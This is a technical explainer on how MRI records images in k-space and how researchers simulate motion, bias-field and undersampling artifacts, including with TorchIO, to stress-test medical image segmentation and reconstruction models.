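# Simulating MRI motion, bias-field and undersampling artifacts to stress-test medical image models

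## How an MRI image is recorded and what can go wrong

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) makes pictures of the inside of the body from radio signals. A strong magnet pulls a small excess of the body's hydrogen nuclei, most of them in water and fat, into line with its field. A radio pulse tips them out of line, and as they recover they give off a faint signal, which antennas close to the skin, called receive coils, pick up. Doctors rely on MRI for soft tissue such as the brain, joints and heart, and it uses no ionising radiation. Its weakness is that a scan takes minutes. A patient who moves, a coil that picks up one side of the head better than the other, or a gap in the measurements will leave a false pattern, called an artifact, in the picture.

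Software now also processes many of these images. A segmentation model outlines a structure such as a tumour, a classification model assigns a label such as "disease present", and a reconstruction model turns incomplete scanner data into an image. Developers mostly train and test these models on good scans. To learn how a model handles bad ones, they can take a clean scan, compute how it would have looked with an artifact, and run the model again on the result. The computation has to simulate how a scanner records an image, which is very different from how a camera does.

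### From radio signal to image

A receive coil measures the combined signal of everything near it, but not where each part of that signal came from. To recover positions, the scanner switches on gradients, extra magnetic fields whose strength changes steadily along one direction. Nuclei at different places then rotate at slightly different rates and fall out of step in a regular, striped pattern. The total signal measures how strongly that pattern is present in the anatomy. Broad stripes correspond to low spatial frequencies and narrow stripes to high ones. The scanner takes this measurement for a grid of stripe patterns, and the resulting grid of values is called k-space.

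An inverse Fourier transform turns the grid into an image by adding all the stripe patterns together, each at its measured strength and position:

ρ(x, y) = ∫∫ S(kx, ky) · e^(i(kx·x + ky·y)) dkx dky

Here ρ is the image, S is the measured signal, and kx and ky are the spatial frequencies along the two image axes. S is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of a wave and whose phase gives the position of its crests.

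Each point of k-space contributes to every pixel. *Cardiovascular magnetic resonance physics for clinicians* (Ridgway, 2010) explains that points near the centre supply broad waves, which provide the overall signal and contrast, while points near the edge supply fine detail. *k-Space tutorial* (Moratal, Vallés-Luch and colleagues, 2008) shows this on a scan of a heart. Keeping only the central region preserved the contrast but removed the outlines, and keeping only the outer region left little except outlines.

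### The slow direction

The scanner fills k-space much faster along one axis than the other. Along the readout (frequency-encoding) direction, it typically records a whole line in about 10 milliseconds, according to Long in *Motion artefacts*, a lecture at Imperial College London. To move to the next line, it must send a new pulse and apply a different gradient along the other axis, the phase-encoding direction. The time between pulses, called the repetition time (TR), is roughly half a second to a second in Long's example. In the basic case, the scan time is TR multiplied by the number of phase-encoding lines, so 256 lines at half a second each take a little over two minutes. The head hardly moves while one line is recorded, but it has time to move between the first line and the last.

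In a 2D scan, the scanner excites one thin slice at a time and fills a two-dimensional k-space for each. In a 3D scan, it excites a whole block and applies phase encoding along two directions, which multiplies the number of lines. Wang, Klug and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation of MRI Motion Correction*, scanned volunteers' heads in 3D at a resolution of 1 mm, on a grid of 222 by 236 phase-encoding positions, or 52,392 lines. The scanner recorded 204 lines in a burst of 1.35 seconds, paused for 1.74 seconds, and repeated this 52 times. This took 2 minutes 40 seconds and measured about one line in five. The full grid would have taken about 13 minutes at that pace. Every line of a 3D scan contributes to every slice, so one nod of the head can damage the whole volume.

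Skipping lines is possible because modern scanners listen with many coils at once. Coil j has its own sensitivity c_j(x, y), high close to the coil and low far from it, and it records

S_j(kx, ky) = ∫∫ c_j(x, y) · ρ(x, y) · e^(−i(kx·x + ky·y)) dx dy

Parallel imaging uses the differences between the coils. If the scanner skips every second line, a plain inverse Fourier transform produces an image in which two copies of the anatomy overlap, so each pixel is the sum of two true pixels. Each coil weights those two pixels differently, so two coils with different sensitivities give two equations in two unknowns, which software can solve. *Reconstruction techniques for accelerating dynamic cardiovascular magnetic resonance imaging* (Phair, Botnar and Prieto, 2025) describes the two classic versions. SENSE separates the overlapping pixels in the image, and GRAPPA estimates the missing lines in k-space.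 This step amplifies noise more as the scan gets faster.

### Why the raw data are usually missing

After the inverse Fourier transform, the scanner commonly merges the coil images by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root. This produces a magnitude image, with one non-negative number per pixel, and discards the phase and the separate coil signals. Radiologists need only the magnitude image, and the raw data are bulky. One scanner produced about 4 terabytes of source data in ten weeks for *MosaicMRI* (2026), a public collection of joint and spine scans. Clinical archives rarely keep raw data, as *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction* (Shang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) points out.

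Research datasets also often lack raw k-space. The review *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026) found raw multi-coil k-space in three of the eleven datasets used by the reconstruction studies it covered. None of those three includes acute stroke cases. ISLES and ATLAS, the public stroke collections with expert outlines, contain only processed images.

Simulating a scanner fault on a stroke scan therefore requires applying the forward Fourier transform to the magnitude image, which yields pseudo k-space that only partly resembles the scanner's data. *Subtle Data Crimes* (Shimron, Tamir, Wang and Lustig, 2021) describes two differences. Many scanners surround the measured k-space with zeros before reconstructing the image, to enlarge it, and combining the coils then fills those outer regions with artificial values. An image without phase also has a symmetrical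 k-space, in which one half determines the other. Both properties make reconstruction easier than with real scanner data. In the paper's experiments on knee scans, twofold zero-padding alone cut the measured error of three reconstruction methods by 26% to 42%.

### What the faults look like

Motion is the first of the three kinds of artifact that simulators imitate. The inverse Fourier transform assumes that the body stayed still. When lines recorded before and after a movement are inconsistent, the image shows blurred edges and ghosting, which means faint copies of the anatomy displaced along the phase-encoding direction, even if the patient moved along the other axis. *Motion Artefacts in MRI* (Zaitsev, Maclaren and Herbst, 2015) relates the number of copies to how often the disturbance recurs. Two ghosts appear if it alters every second line, and four if it alters every fourth. Irregular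 movement produces many overlapping copies, which can look like stripes. Movement sometimes leaves fine concentric arcs. It can also disturb the magnetic field or weaken the signal, which darkens parts of the image.

How much a movement damages the image depends heavily on when it happens and on the order in which the scanner records k-space. Zaitsev and colleagues simulated a single sudden turn of 10° at different moments in a scan of a test pattern. The damage was negligible if the turn made only an eighth of k-space inconsistent with the rest, and hardly any artifact appeared as long as the inconsistent lines lay in the outer half. A scan that starts at the centre and works outwards was affected even less, because it had already recorded the centre before the turn. When lines were recorded in sequence, a slow, steady drift did less harm than it would to a photograph with the same exposure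 time, but the same drift caused clear ghosts when the lines were interleaved, meaning that the scanner made several passes through k-space.

The second family of artifacts is uneven brightness, which leaves the anatomy sharp. If the merged image is the square root of the summed squares of the coil images, then each pixel equals the true signal multiplied by √(Σ|c_j|²), a factor that changes smoothly across the image. The radio pulse may also excite some regions more strongly than others. The resulting smooth multiplier is called the bias field, and it makes tissue near a coil look brighter than the same tissue deeper in the head. Correction software can remove part of it, and a trained reader can usually look past what remains, but a model that relies on absolute brightness may be less accurate.

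The third family covers k-space data that are absent or corrupt:

| Fault in k-space | What a radiologist sees |
|---|---|
| Regularly skipped lines, with no parallel imaging to compensate | The anatomy folds over on itself in overlapping copies |
| Missing outer lines | Lost detail, with ripples beside sharp boundaries (ringing) |
| A few points with wildly wrong values (spikes) | Stripes across the whole image, sometimes criss-crossed (herringbone) |

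Spikes can come from gradients that switch very rapidly or from electronic equipment in the scanner room. Moratal and colleagues show that the position of the bad data point sets the angle and spacing of the stripes, and that its intensity sets their strength. Missing outer lines are often harmless. Moratal and colleagues note that a scan with 80% of its lines usually looks much the same as a full one.

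### How common and how costly motion is

Most estimates of the burden of motion go back to a survey published in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* in July 2015 by Jalal Andre, a radiologist at the University of Washington, and his group. It covered 192 examinations on three scanners during one randomly chosen week in April 2014, 90% of them of the brain, spine and neighbouring regions. Neuroradiologists graded the images without knowing the patients' histories or whether they were outpatients. An examination consists of several sequences, which are separate runs of the scanner with different settings. Walter's *Patient motion during MRI is $115,000 problem* reports that 727 of the 1,238 sequences (59%) showed at least minimal motion and 203 (16%) showed moderate or severe motion. Technologists repeated 68 sequences in 38 patients, or about one examination in five. RSNA's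 *Your Donations in Action*, a page from the Radiological Society of North America on Andre's research, reports significant motion in 29.4% of inpatient and emergency examinations and 7.5% of outpatient ones.

The repeats took 278.5 minutes, which at $592 an hour comes to about $2,750 for the week and over $140,000 for a year. They came from three scanners, so the annual loss was closer to $48,000 per scanner, although AuntMinnie's *Repeat MRI scans due to patient motion mean lost revenue* presents the full sum as the loss per scanner. Later papers quote $115,000 per scanner, which seems to come from the study's low estimate of $347,000 a year for redoing all 203 sequences with moderate or severe motion, since a third of that is about $115,700. If so, most of the quoted figure is the estimated cost of repeats that were never done.

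Andre's group later replaced the one-week sample with scanner log files covering 142,668 sequences over 1,008 days. Repeats made up 12.3% of the sequences and early stops another 4.5%, which cost $82,590 per scanner per year at the same hourly rate. The sample is far larger, but a logged repeat does not necessarily mean that the patient moved. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* (Safari, Eidex and colleagues, 2025) cites a much higher cost from earlier literature, over $300,000 per scanner. That is close to the $296,092 that Andre, Mossa-Bosha and colleagues had estimated for their whole institution in a conference abstract, which makes the per-scanner figure somewhat suspect.

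Children move more than adults during scans. In *Clinical Impact of Ultrafast Cranial MRI Implementation in Children*, 40.1% of 404 rapid head examinations in children under six showed pronounced motion artifacts and 27.7% mild ones, even though most took less than two minutes. Only one examination was too poor to use. Scans with visible motion are often good enough to answer the doctor's question, so they stay in the archive, and any software that later processes them has to handle the artifacts.

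### Stress tests and the Dice score

A stress test keeps the patient and the correct answer fixed and changes only the artifact, usually in steps of rising severity. The developer records how the model's output changes at each step. This is seldom possible with real bad scans, because few patients also have a clean scan from the same session. Wang, Noll and colleagues (2022), in *Simulated MRI Artifacts*, borrow the idea from aviation and nuclear engineering, where engineers list the ways a system can fail and rate each one by its severity, how often it occurs and how easily someone would notice it. Simulation addresses severity, but estimates of how often a fault occurs have to come from surveys such as Andre's.

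High accuracy on curated scans is weak evidence that a model will avoid these failures. If a research collection leaves out scans with moderate or severe motion, a score on it doesn't measure performance on such scans, which made up 16% of the sequences in Andre's week. Reconstruction models have a related weakness when the scanner changes. Shang and colleagues trained several on one large brain dataset, and the best of them lost up to 10 decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio on data from elsewhere, roughly a tenfold rise in squared error. The failures can also be hard to spot. Studies reviewed in *Estimation of head motion in structural MRI* found that automatic tools measure less grey matter as motion gets worse, but a slightly low volume still looks plausible.

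For segmentation, the usual yardstick is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by their combined size:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Suppose a radiologist marks 100 voxels (the 3D equivalent of pixels) as tumour, the model marks 80, and 60 of them coincide. The Dice score is 2 × 60 / (100 + 80), or 0.67. Missing the same number of voxels lowers the score more for a small structure than for a large one. A model that misses 3 voxels of a 10-voxel lesion scores 0.82, while missing 3 voxels of a whole brain would not change the second decimal place.

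Some stress tests have no radiologist's outline, so they compute a consistency Dice between the model's outputs on the clean and corrupted scans. If the model above marks 70 voxels on the corrupted scan, 65 of which it also marked on the clean one, the consistency Dice is 2 × 65 / (80 + 70), or 0.87. But if only 50 of the 70 lie inside the radiologist's outline, the true Dice score has fallen to 0.59.

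## Simulating patient motion in k-space

Patient movement makes the lines of k-space inconsistent with one another, and a simulator can reproduce this from a single clean image. It makes copies of the image in several positions, takes part of k-space from each copy, and transforms the combined k-space back into an image. This is the most common kind of simulation in research on removing motion artifacts, according to *Performance of a GPU- and time-efficient pseudo-3D network for magnetic resonance image super-resolution and motion artifact reduction* (2026).

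### What a movement does to k-space

Two theorems about the Fourier transform predict how k-space changes when the body moves. The shift theorem covers movement without turning. If the body moves by a along x and by b along y, then

S′(kx, ky) = S(kx, ky) · e^(−i(kx·a + ky·b))

where S is the k-space of the body in its first position and S′ is the k-space in its second. The exponential has a magnitude of 1, so a shift changes only the phase of each value. Each value stands for a wave, and moving the body carries the crests along without making the wave stronger or weaker. The same shift is a larger fraction of a narrow wave than of a broad one, so the phase change grows in proportion to the distance from the centre of k-space. This pattern is known as a linear phase, or phase ramp.

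Suppose that the image is N pixels wide along the phase-encoding direction, and that line k of k-space holds the waves with k crests across that width. A shift of d pixels in that direction changes the phase of line k by

360° × k × d / N

The central line, k = 0, does not change at all.

The rotation theorem covers turning. If the body turns by an angle θ, its k-space turns by the same angle about its centre:

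S′(k) = S(R⁻¹k)

Here k is a point in k-space and R is the rotation matrix. A rotation by θ radians moves a value at distance r from the centre by about r × θ. A 10° turn therefore moves a value 8 grid points from the centre by about 1.4 points, and a value at the edge of a 256-line grid, 128 points out, by about 22. The scanner keeps measuring the same grid, so every line measured after the turn is tilted in k-space relative to the head.

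The theorem in this form assumes that the body rotates about the centre of the image. A nodding head pivots further back or lower down, so its motion is equivalent to a rotation about the image centre plus a shift. For a 5° nod about a point 100 mm from the image centre, the shift is 2 × 100 × sin 2.5°, or 8.7 mm. A nod therefore changes both the phase and the position of k-space values.

The theorems can also be used to correct motion. *MoSAIK* (Dabrowski, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) estimates how a patient's head moved during the scan. It then cancels each shift by multiplying the data by the opposite phase ramp, and accounts for each rotation by treating the k-space line as if the scanner had recorded it at rotated coordinates.

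### The composite method

Shaw, Sudre and colleagues (2019), in *MRI k-Space Motion Artefact Augmentation*, introduced a method for adding motion to clean 3D scans, and their journal article *A k-Space Model of Movement Artefacts* (2019) gives the full algorithm. They wanted to train segmentation models on brain scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a large research collection, and they started from magnitude images. The algorithm has five steps:

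1. Draw a random series of movements. Each has a rotation of up to 30° and a translation of up to 10 mm on each of the three axes, and a moment in the scan when it happens. Poisson distributions make small movements common and large ones rare, and every moment is equally likely. Between movements the head holds still.
2. Adjust the whole series so that the head stays, on average, where it was in the clean scan. Shaw and colleagues call this "demeaning".
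3. Rotate and shift the clean volume into each pose, and compute the Fourier transform of each result. Every pose starts from the clean volume, because each rotation involves interpolating between voxels and the errors would otherwise pile up.
4. Fill one k-space from all the poses. Each pose supplies the stretch that the scanner would have recorded while the head held it.
5. Apply the inverse Fourier transform and keep the magnitude.

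In symbols, the fourth step is

K = Σ M_i · K_i

where K_i is the k-space of the volume in pose i, and M_i is a mask that equals 1 at the points recorded during that pose and 0 elsewhere. On volumes of about 256 × 256 × 256 voxels, the whole procedure took around 30 seconds per scan on an ordinary processor, mostly for the rotations and the Fourier transforms.

The second step keeps the expert's outline, which was drawn on the clean scan, valid for the corrupted one. Suppose the simulated head drifts by 2 pixels and the structure of interest is 10 pixels thick in that direction. A model that outlines the structure perfectly in its new position will overlap the old outline by only 8 pixels in 10, so its Dice score will drop to 0.8 for a reason unrelated to image quality.

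To prevent this, Shaw and colleagues compute an average pose and remove it from every pose in the series. They average the logarithms of the movement matrices because rotations do not average like ordinary numbers. They weight each pose by the sum of the voxel values in an image reconstructed from only the k-space points recorded during that pose. Taken literally, this formula gives all the weight to the pose the head held when the centre of k-space was recorded, because the sum of an image's voxels equals its k-space value at k = 0. If the program sums magnitudes instead, the other poses get some weight, but the pose at the centre still dominates. This makes sense because the centre of k-space fixes where the anatomy appears.

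No adjustment helps if the patient spends half the scan in one position and half in another. Shaw and colleagues point out that the true outline then has no single correct position, and that the only correct output would be an uncertain one. This partly explains low Dice scores on the most severe simulated scans.

### The same movement at two moments

Suppose a scan has 256 phase-encoding lines, numbered from −128 to 127 and recorded in that order. Partway through, the patient shifts by 2 pixels along the phase-encoding direction and then stays still. By the formula above, the shift changes the phase of each later line k by 360° × k × 2 / 256, or about 2.8° for each line away from the centre.

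| Line | Width of one wave | Phase error from a 2-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (uniform brightness) | 0° |
| 8 | 32 pixels | 22.5° |
| 32 | 8 pixels | 90° |
| 64 | 4 pixels | 180° |
| 127 | about 2 pixels | 357° |

At line 64, the waves are 4 pixels wide, so a 2-pixel shift puts the crests exactly where the troughs were. At line 127, the same shift is almost one full wave, so the pattern nearly lines up with its original position.

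Suppose first that the patient moves just after line 63. Lines 64 to 127, an outer quarter of k-space, then come from the new position. The other 192 lines agree with each other and include everything near the centre, so the contrast and the position of the anatomy stay the same and only fine detail changes. Every wave in the image is the sum of two k-space values on opposite sides of the centre. At lines 64 and −64 those two values now oppose each other, so waves about 4 pixels wide largely vanish from bright tissue. The image has slightly softer edges with faint ripples beside them.

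If the patient instead moves just before line −8, lines −128 to −9 come from the old position and lines −8 to 127, including the centre, come from the new one. The anatomy appears 2 pixels from where it was, and the 120 earlier lines, nearly half of k-space, are inconsistent with it. The phase errors start at 25° at line −9, among waves about 28 pixels wide that carry much of the image's signal. The same movement as before therefore causes visible blurring and ghosting.

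These two cases match what Shaw and colleagues describe, where movement near the centre of k-space tends to cause ghosting and movement near the edge tends to cause ringing. They also say that the most common result in practice is a slight blur from small movements spread over the scan. The two cases also fit the test-pattern simulation by Zaitsev and colleagues.

If the patient instead shifts along the readout direction, the phase ramp runs along each line rather than from line to line. The central line is then affected too, with an error at every point except the middle one.

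Zaitsev and colleagues found that the recording order also changes the outcome. The size of a movement in degrees or millimetres is therefore a poor measure of severity unless the developer also fixes the timing and recording order.

### TorchIO's version

Many developers run this simulation through TorchIO, an open-source Python library for loading and preparing medical images (Pérez-García, Sparks and Ourselin, 2021). It works alongside PyTorch, a common framework for training neural networks, and had more than 7,000 downloads a month by July 2021. Its main purpose is augmentation, which means randomly altering training images so that a model trains on more varied data. Each kind of alteration is a "transform".

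TorchIO treats motion as an intensity transform, which changes only the scan, unlike spatial transforms such as rotation, which change the scan and the expert's outline together. Because the outline stays in place, the test is fair only if the anatomy does too. The library also saves the random values behind each transform, so a developer can apply the same simulated movement again, for example to compare two models.

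The documentation for TorchIO's *RandomMotion* lists four main settings:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| degrees | 10 | Rotation about each axis, drawn evenly between −10° and 10° |
| translation | 10 | Shift along each axis, drawn evenly between −10 and 10 mm |
| num_transforms | 2 | Number of movements; two movements give three positions |
| image_interpolation | linear | How the program estimates values between voxels |

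TorchIO's motion transform follows the method of Shaw and colleagues, but its developer described the transform in a GitHub discussion as a bit simplified. The released code differs from that method in several ways that affect a stress test.

TorchIO's default motion settings are harsh for head scans. Shaw and colleagues made large movements rare, whereas TorchIO makes every size up to its limit equally likely. The default limit for rotations is 10°, so half of them exceed 5°. Each simulated scan has two movements, each with rotations about three axes, so 63 in 64 scans contain at least one rotation above 5°. Dabrowski and colleagues regard about 5° in either direction as the realistic range for a head in a padded coil.

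The program also draws each pose independently, relative to the original position, so the movements don't accumulate. Instead of computing an average pose, a short function swaps the pieces so that data from the unmoved head fills the part of k-space that contains the centre. With the default settings, the simulated patient begins the scan out of position, returns to the original position for the middle, and then moves away again. This shortcut keeps the anatomy aligned with the outline, and it is legitimate because only the difference between poses creates an artifact.

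Changing num_transforms in TorchIO changes how close the movements come to the centre of k-space as well as how many there are, so the damage may not rise steadily with the number of movements. TorchIO spaces the movements evenly through the scan, then shifts each one earlier or later by up to 30% of the spacing. A single movement falls between 35% and 65% of the way through the scan and can land on the centre. With two movements, the first falls between 23% and 43% and the second between 57% and 77%, so at least the central 13% of k-space, about 34 lines in 256, always comes from the unmoved head. With three, the middle one falls between 42.5% and 57.5% and can again land on the centre.

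The released version always splits k-space along the third axis of the stored image. For brain scans in the usual orientation, this is the head-to-foot direction, which is only sometimes the phase-encoding direction. Developers can work around this by reorienting the image first.

TorchIO also differs from the composite method in its final step. K-space assembled from several head positions lacks the symmetry of a magnitude image's k-space, so the inverse transform produces complex numbers. Shaw and colleagues take the magnitude of these numbers, as scanners commonly do, while TorchIO keeps the real part. The results nearly agree in bright tissue, where the imaginary part is comparatively small. They differ in the dark air around the head, where ghosts are easiest to see and the real part can be negative.

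The centre of rotation is worth checking before a test. The code sets the pivot of each rotation at the centre of the image, but rebuilds the movement from its rotation matrix and translation alone. This appears to discard the pivot, which would leave the rotation centred on the origin of the image's coordinate system. In many brain scans the origin lies inside the head, so the effect is modest. But if a developer passes in a bare array with no position data, the origin is a corner voxel. A 10° turn about one axis would then move the middle of a 256-voxel cube about 32 mm, on top of the requested translation.

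In mid-2026, the development version of TorchIO had a redesigned *Motion* transform that picks the axis at random and can draw separate movements for each scan in a batch. The default numbers are unchanged, but translation is now in voxels instead of millimetres. On a scan with voxels of 0.4 × 0.4 × 4 mm, a limit of 10 would allow shifts of 4 mm within a slice and 40 mm across slices. Developers who upgrade without adjusting this setting could get a very different test. The documentation also doesn't specify which part of k-space keeps the unmoved pose, so it makes sense to check that the anatomy still lines up with its outline.

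Drawing motion parameters at random suits training, where the aim is variety, but it suits measurement less well because two scans at the same nominal setting can look very different. *Simulating rigid head motion artifacts on brain magnitude MRI data* describes a modified TorchIO in which the user sets each rotation, its timing and the phase-encoding direction explicitly. In the GitHub discussion, a user asked for a simple way to control how visible the motion was, and the developer suggested blending the corrupted image with the original. Blending varies the severity smoothly, but an equal blend of the original and an image corrupted by a 10° rotation is not the image that a 5° rotation would produce.

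### Other ways to corrupt the lines

Rotating a whole volume several times is slow, and some groups skip it by using the shift theorem directly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *FRNET*, trained a model to separate the brain from the skull in scans of infants. They transformed each scan into pseudo k-space and multiplied every line by a random phase,

e^(i(ky·σy + kz·σz))

where ky and kz are the coordinates of the line along the two phase-encoding directions and σy and σz are random amounts of motion from a Gaussian distribution. Zhang and colleagues made two corrupted copies of each training scan, one with a standard deviation of 0.3 and one with 1.0. By the shift theorem, this amounts to a head that jumps to a new position for each line and never turns. It needs only one forward and one inverse transform, and it avoids interpolation. But a real head cannot jump back and forth at random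 from one line to the next, and the disagreement between neighbouring lines spreads across the picture more like noise than like distinct ghosts.

The review by Safari and colleagues describes a version that leaves the centre alone. The program picks a random set of lines and gives each a phase error of

φ(ky) = ky·Δ if |ky| > k0, and 0 otherwise

Here Δ sets the severity and k0 marks the edge of the protected region. Protecting the centre of k-space imitates a scan that starts there, with a patient who holds still at first and moves later. In a scan that records its lines from one edge to the other, the patient could also move during the central lines, which does the most damage. The simulation leaves out this case, so a model that passes the test may still fail on it.

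Other groups splice blocks of k-space lines in two dimensions. *Evaluation of motion artefact reduction depending on the artefacts' directions in head MRI* (2023) describes making 80 altered copies of each slice, with shifts of up to 10 pixels vertically, horizontally and diagonally in one-pixel steps, and rotations of up to 5° in half-degree steps. A program then chose random runs of consecutive lines from these copies. Working slice by slice takes little computation, but it excludes nodding, which moves tissue out of a horizontal slice and brings other tissue in. In the 2026 pseudo-3D study, the simulated motion was not random. It consisted of repeated 5° turns and 5° nods, and only how long and how often the head left its resting position varied. This makes each severity level reproducible, though few patients move so regularly.

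Simulating heart motion takes a different approach because the heart changes shape. A cine scan is a short film of the beating heart. One beat is too brief to record a full k-space for every frame, so the scanner collects a few lines per frame in each beat and combines lines from many beats, using an electrocardiogram (ECG) to sort them into the right frames. If the scanner misreads the ECG signal, or the heart skips a beat, lines end up in the wrong frame, which is called mistriggering.

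In *Deep Learning using K-space Based Data Augmentation for Automated Cardiac MR Motion Artefact Detection* (2018), Oksuz, Ruijsink and colleagues simulated motion artefacts in 50-frame films from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They transformed each frame into pseudo k-space and replaced one line in three with the same line from another frame, chosen with a random offset in time. Adding these films to the training data helped their detector find more of the real faulty scans. A later paper, *Automatic CNN-based detection of cardiac MR motion artefacts using k-space data augmentation* (2019), ordered the training examples by the severity of the simulated artefacts.

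Line swapping has an advantage over the rigid method because the replacement lines come from the patient's own heart in a different shape, so nobody has to model how the muscle deforms. The regular one-in-three pattern is artificial, because a real misread beat would misplace whichever lines the scanner collected during that beat and could leave the rest of the film untouched.

### What a magnitude image leaves out

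All the simulations described so far, except the one in *MoSAIK*, start from finished images, so they lack some of the physics of a real scan. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge this and list phase as the first omission. A real image has a phase that varies across the head, and without it the simulated artifact only approximates the true one.

In a real scan the coils stay still while the head moves, so tissue becomes brighter as it approaches a coil and dimmer as it moves away. A magnitude image already contains the uneven brightness caused by coil sensitivities, so the simulator incorrectly rotates that shading with the head.

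Parallel imaging can worsen motion artifacts. GRAPPA learns how to fill in skipped lines from a small block of fully measured lines near the centre of k-space. If the head moves, the measured lines on either side of a gap may come from different poses, and this inconsistency carries over into the filled-in lines. TorchIO simulates neither the skipped lines nor the step that fills them in.

Many clinical scans also record k-space in a very different order from TorchIO's slabs. Dabrowski and colleagues worked with turbo spin-echo, a routine sequence for brain imaging that records a train of lines after each excitation. Their scans had 504 lines per slice and 18 lines per train, with each train's lines spaced evenly across k-space. Each slice therefore took 28 trains, about 6 seconds apart. If the patient moves halfway through, the lines recorded afterwards are scattered from the centre to the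 edge of k-space, and no setting of the released TorchIO transform produces that pattern.

The scanner also acquires different slices at different times, so a brief movement can corrupt some slices and spare others. The composite method treats the volume as a single 3D scan, and other simulators repeat one pattern throughout the stack. *AI in motion* compared simulated artifacts with real ones in leg scans. The simulated artifacts scored between 3.6 and 3.8 for similarity within a slice, but between 2.6 and 3.1 across slices. The real artifacts varied in location and strength from slice to slice, but the simulated ones did not.

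Motion also affects the signal itself in two ways. The first is through spin history. Tissue needs time to recover after each radio pulse before it gives a full signal, and the scan depends on every slice having the same recovery time. When movement carries tissue in from a neighboring slice, that tissue has a different history of pulses and may look too dark or too bright. The second is through the magnetic field. The head distorts the field slightly, especially near air-filled spaces such as the sinuses, and the distortion changes when the head tilts. This adds phase errors and geometric warping that rotating a finished image cannot reproduce.

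Rigid simulators also leave out movement that changes the body's shape. The skull moves as one piece, but the jaw, tongue and neck change position when a patient swallows. Shaw and colleagues note that real patients move in habitual ways, such as nodding with each swallow, while their program draws movements at random.

The simulator can also add blur through interpolation. TorchIO's default linear interpolation estimates a value between two voxels by averaging them, which blurs the moved copy. In the worst case, a shift of half a voxel, it weakens a 4-voxel wave to 71% of its strength and erases the finest detail. TorchIO uses the moved copies for the outer parts of k-space, where this loss is greatest. Some of the blur in its simulated scans therefore comes from interpolation and would be mistaken for an effect of motion in a stress test. The b-spline interpolation that Shaw and colleagues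 chose loses less detail.

Shaw and colleagues list other influences, including pulse timings and gradient ramp-up, and argue that a simulator with all of them would be too slow to produce enough training data. They ask how much realism is enough for the results to carry over to real scans. A rough simulation may be enough for training, since a model can benefit from examples that are only similar to real ones. Stress tests have to meet a higher standard, because developers want to use the drop in Dice to predict the drop on real scans.

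### Simulators that restore some of the physics

Wu, Sokolska and colleagues, in *Enhanced motion artifact simulator for structural MRI with MP-RAGE sequence*, a 2024 conference abstract, extended TorchIO to simulate motion in MP-RAGE, a standard 3D sequence for detailed brain anatomy. Their program lets the user choose the phase-encoding direction, adds simulated coils, and skips k-space lines and then fills them in with GRAPPA. To follow the physics, the program moves the head before multiplying each moved copy by the fixed coil sensitivities. It then transforms each copy to k-space, removes the skipped lines, and combines the poses separately for each coil. GRAPPA then estimates the missing lines, and the program merges the coil images.

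They placed eight coils, one at each corner of the volume, with a sensitivity that falls off with distance d as e^(−d²/(2c²)), where c is 0.3. For GRAPPA they kept every second line and 24 fully sampled central lines. The additions turned out to matter unequally:

- Changing the phase-encoding direction moved the ghosts to the matching direction, as the theory predicts. Scans from a public autism dataset show real ghosts in both the left–right and the front–back direction, while TorchIO offered only head–foot.
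- Adding coils made the middle of the head darker but left the pattern of the motion artifact unchanged.
- Adding GRAPPA strengthened the artifacts, and with the larger of two simulated movements it produced extra folded copies of the anatomy. A real scan of the same person, who had moved considerably, showed similar copies.

The third result is the most important for stress tests because most modern scans skip lines, and a simulator without that step leaves out a kind of error that a model will encounter in practice. The evidence is thin, however, because Wu and colleagues compared only a few images, by eye and with difference maps, and reported no measure of how closely the simulated and real artifacts agreed. Their coils were also smooth mathematical shapes, much simpler than the 16 to 64 coils Dabrowski and colleagues recorded from.

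Dabrowski and colleagues avoided the magnitude image altogether. They collected raw multi-coil data from two clinical scanners and kept 53 scans without motion, 22 of them of patients and 31 of phantoms, which are test objects. Their simulation follows this model:

y = Σ P_t · F · C · M_t · x

From right to left, x is the clean image, M_t moves it into the head's pose at time t, C multiplies it by the coil sensitivities, F is the Fourier transform, and P_t keeps only the lines the scanner recorded at time t. Summing over all time steps gives the corrupted k-space y. The structure is the same as in the composite method, with P_t in place of the mask M_i. The main differences are the coils and the source of the timings. The program reads which lines belong to each train from the scanner's records, so a simulated movement corrupts the same comb of lines that a real one would.

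They generated a million corrupted examples from the 53 scans. Each contained between 1 and 32 movements, with rotations drawn from six Gaussian distributions whose standard deviations ran from 0.25° to 2.5°. The largest of these is well below what TorchIO's defaults produce. They derived the shifts from the rotations, using a random pivot near the image centre, so that the two were linked as they are in a real head. They also simulated the three movements they had asked a volunteer to make during a scan, and the simulated artifacts looked much like the real ones. They did not measure the volunteer's actual movements, so they could only compare the artifacts visually.

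This simulator moves the head only within the plane of each slice, so it cannot reproduce a nod in horizontal slices. It also does not model spin history or changes in the magnetic field. Because it needs raw data and scanner timings, it cannot be used with the stroke collections or most other public datasets with expert outlines.

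## Simulating uneven image brightness (the bias field)

Uneven brightness is much easier to simulate than motion, because the program can work on the finished image and never needs k-space. It multiplies each voxel by the local value of the bias field, called the gain. The anatomy doesn't move, so the expert's outline stays valid. The usual model is

v(x) = u(x) · B(x) + n(x)

where u is the true image, B is the bias field, n is noise and v is the image that comes out of the scanner. *Realistic Image Normalization for Multi-Domain Segmentation* (2020) used this formula to alter about half of the patches on which it trained a brain segmentation model. The field B has to be smooth and positive everywhere.

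Where the noise is small, taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, log v = log u + log B. *Elucidating the Design Space of Arbitrary-Noise-Based Diffusion Models* (2025) takes this step before training a network to remove bias fields. Several field generators also work on the logarithmic scale and exponentiate at the end, so the gain is always positive.

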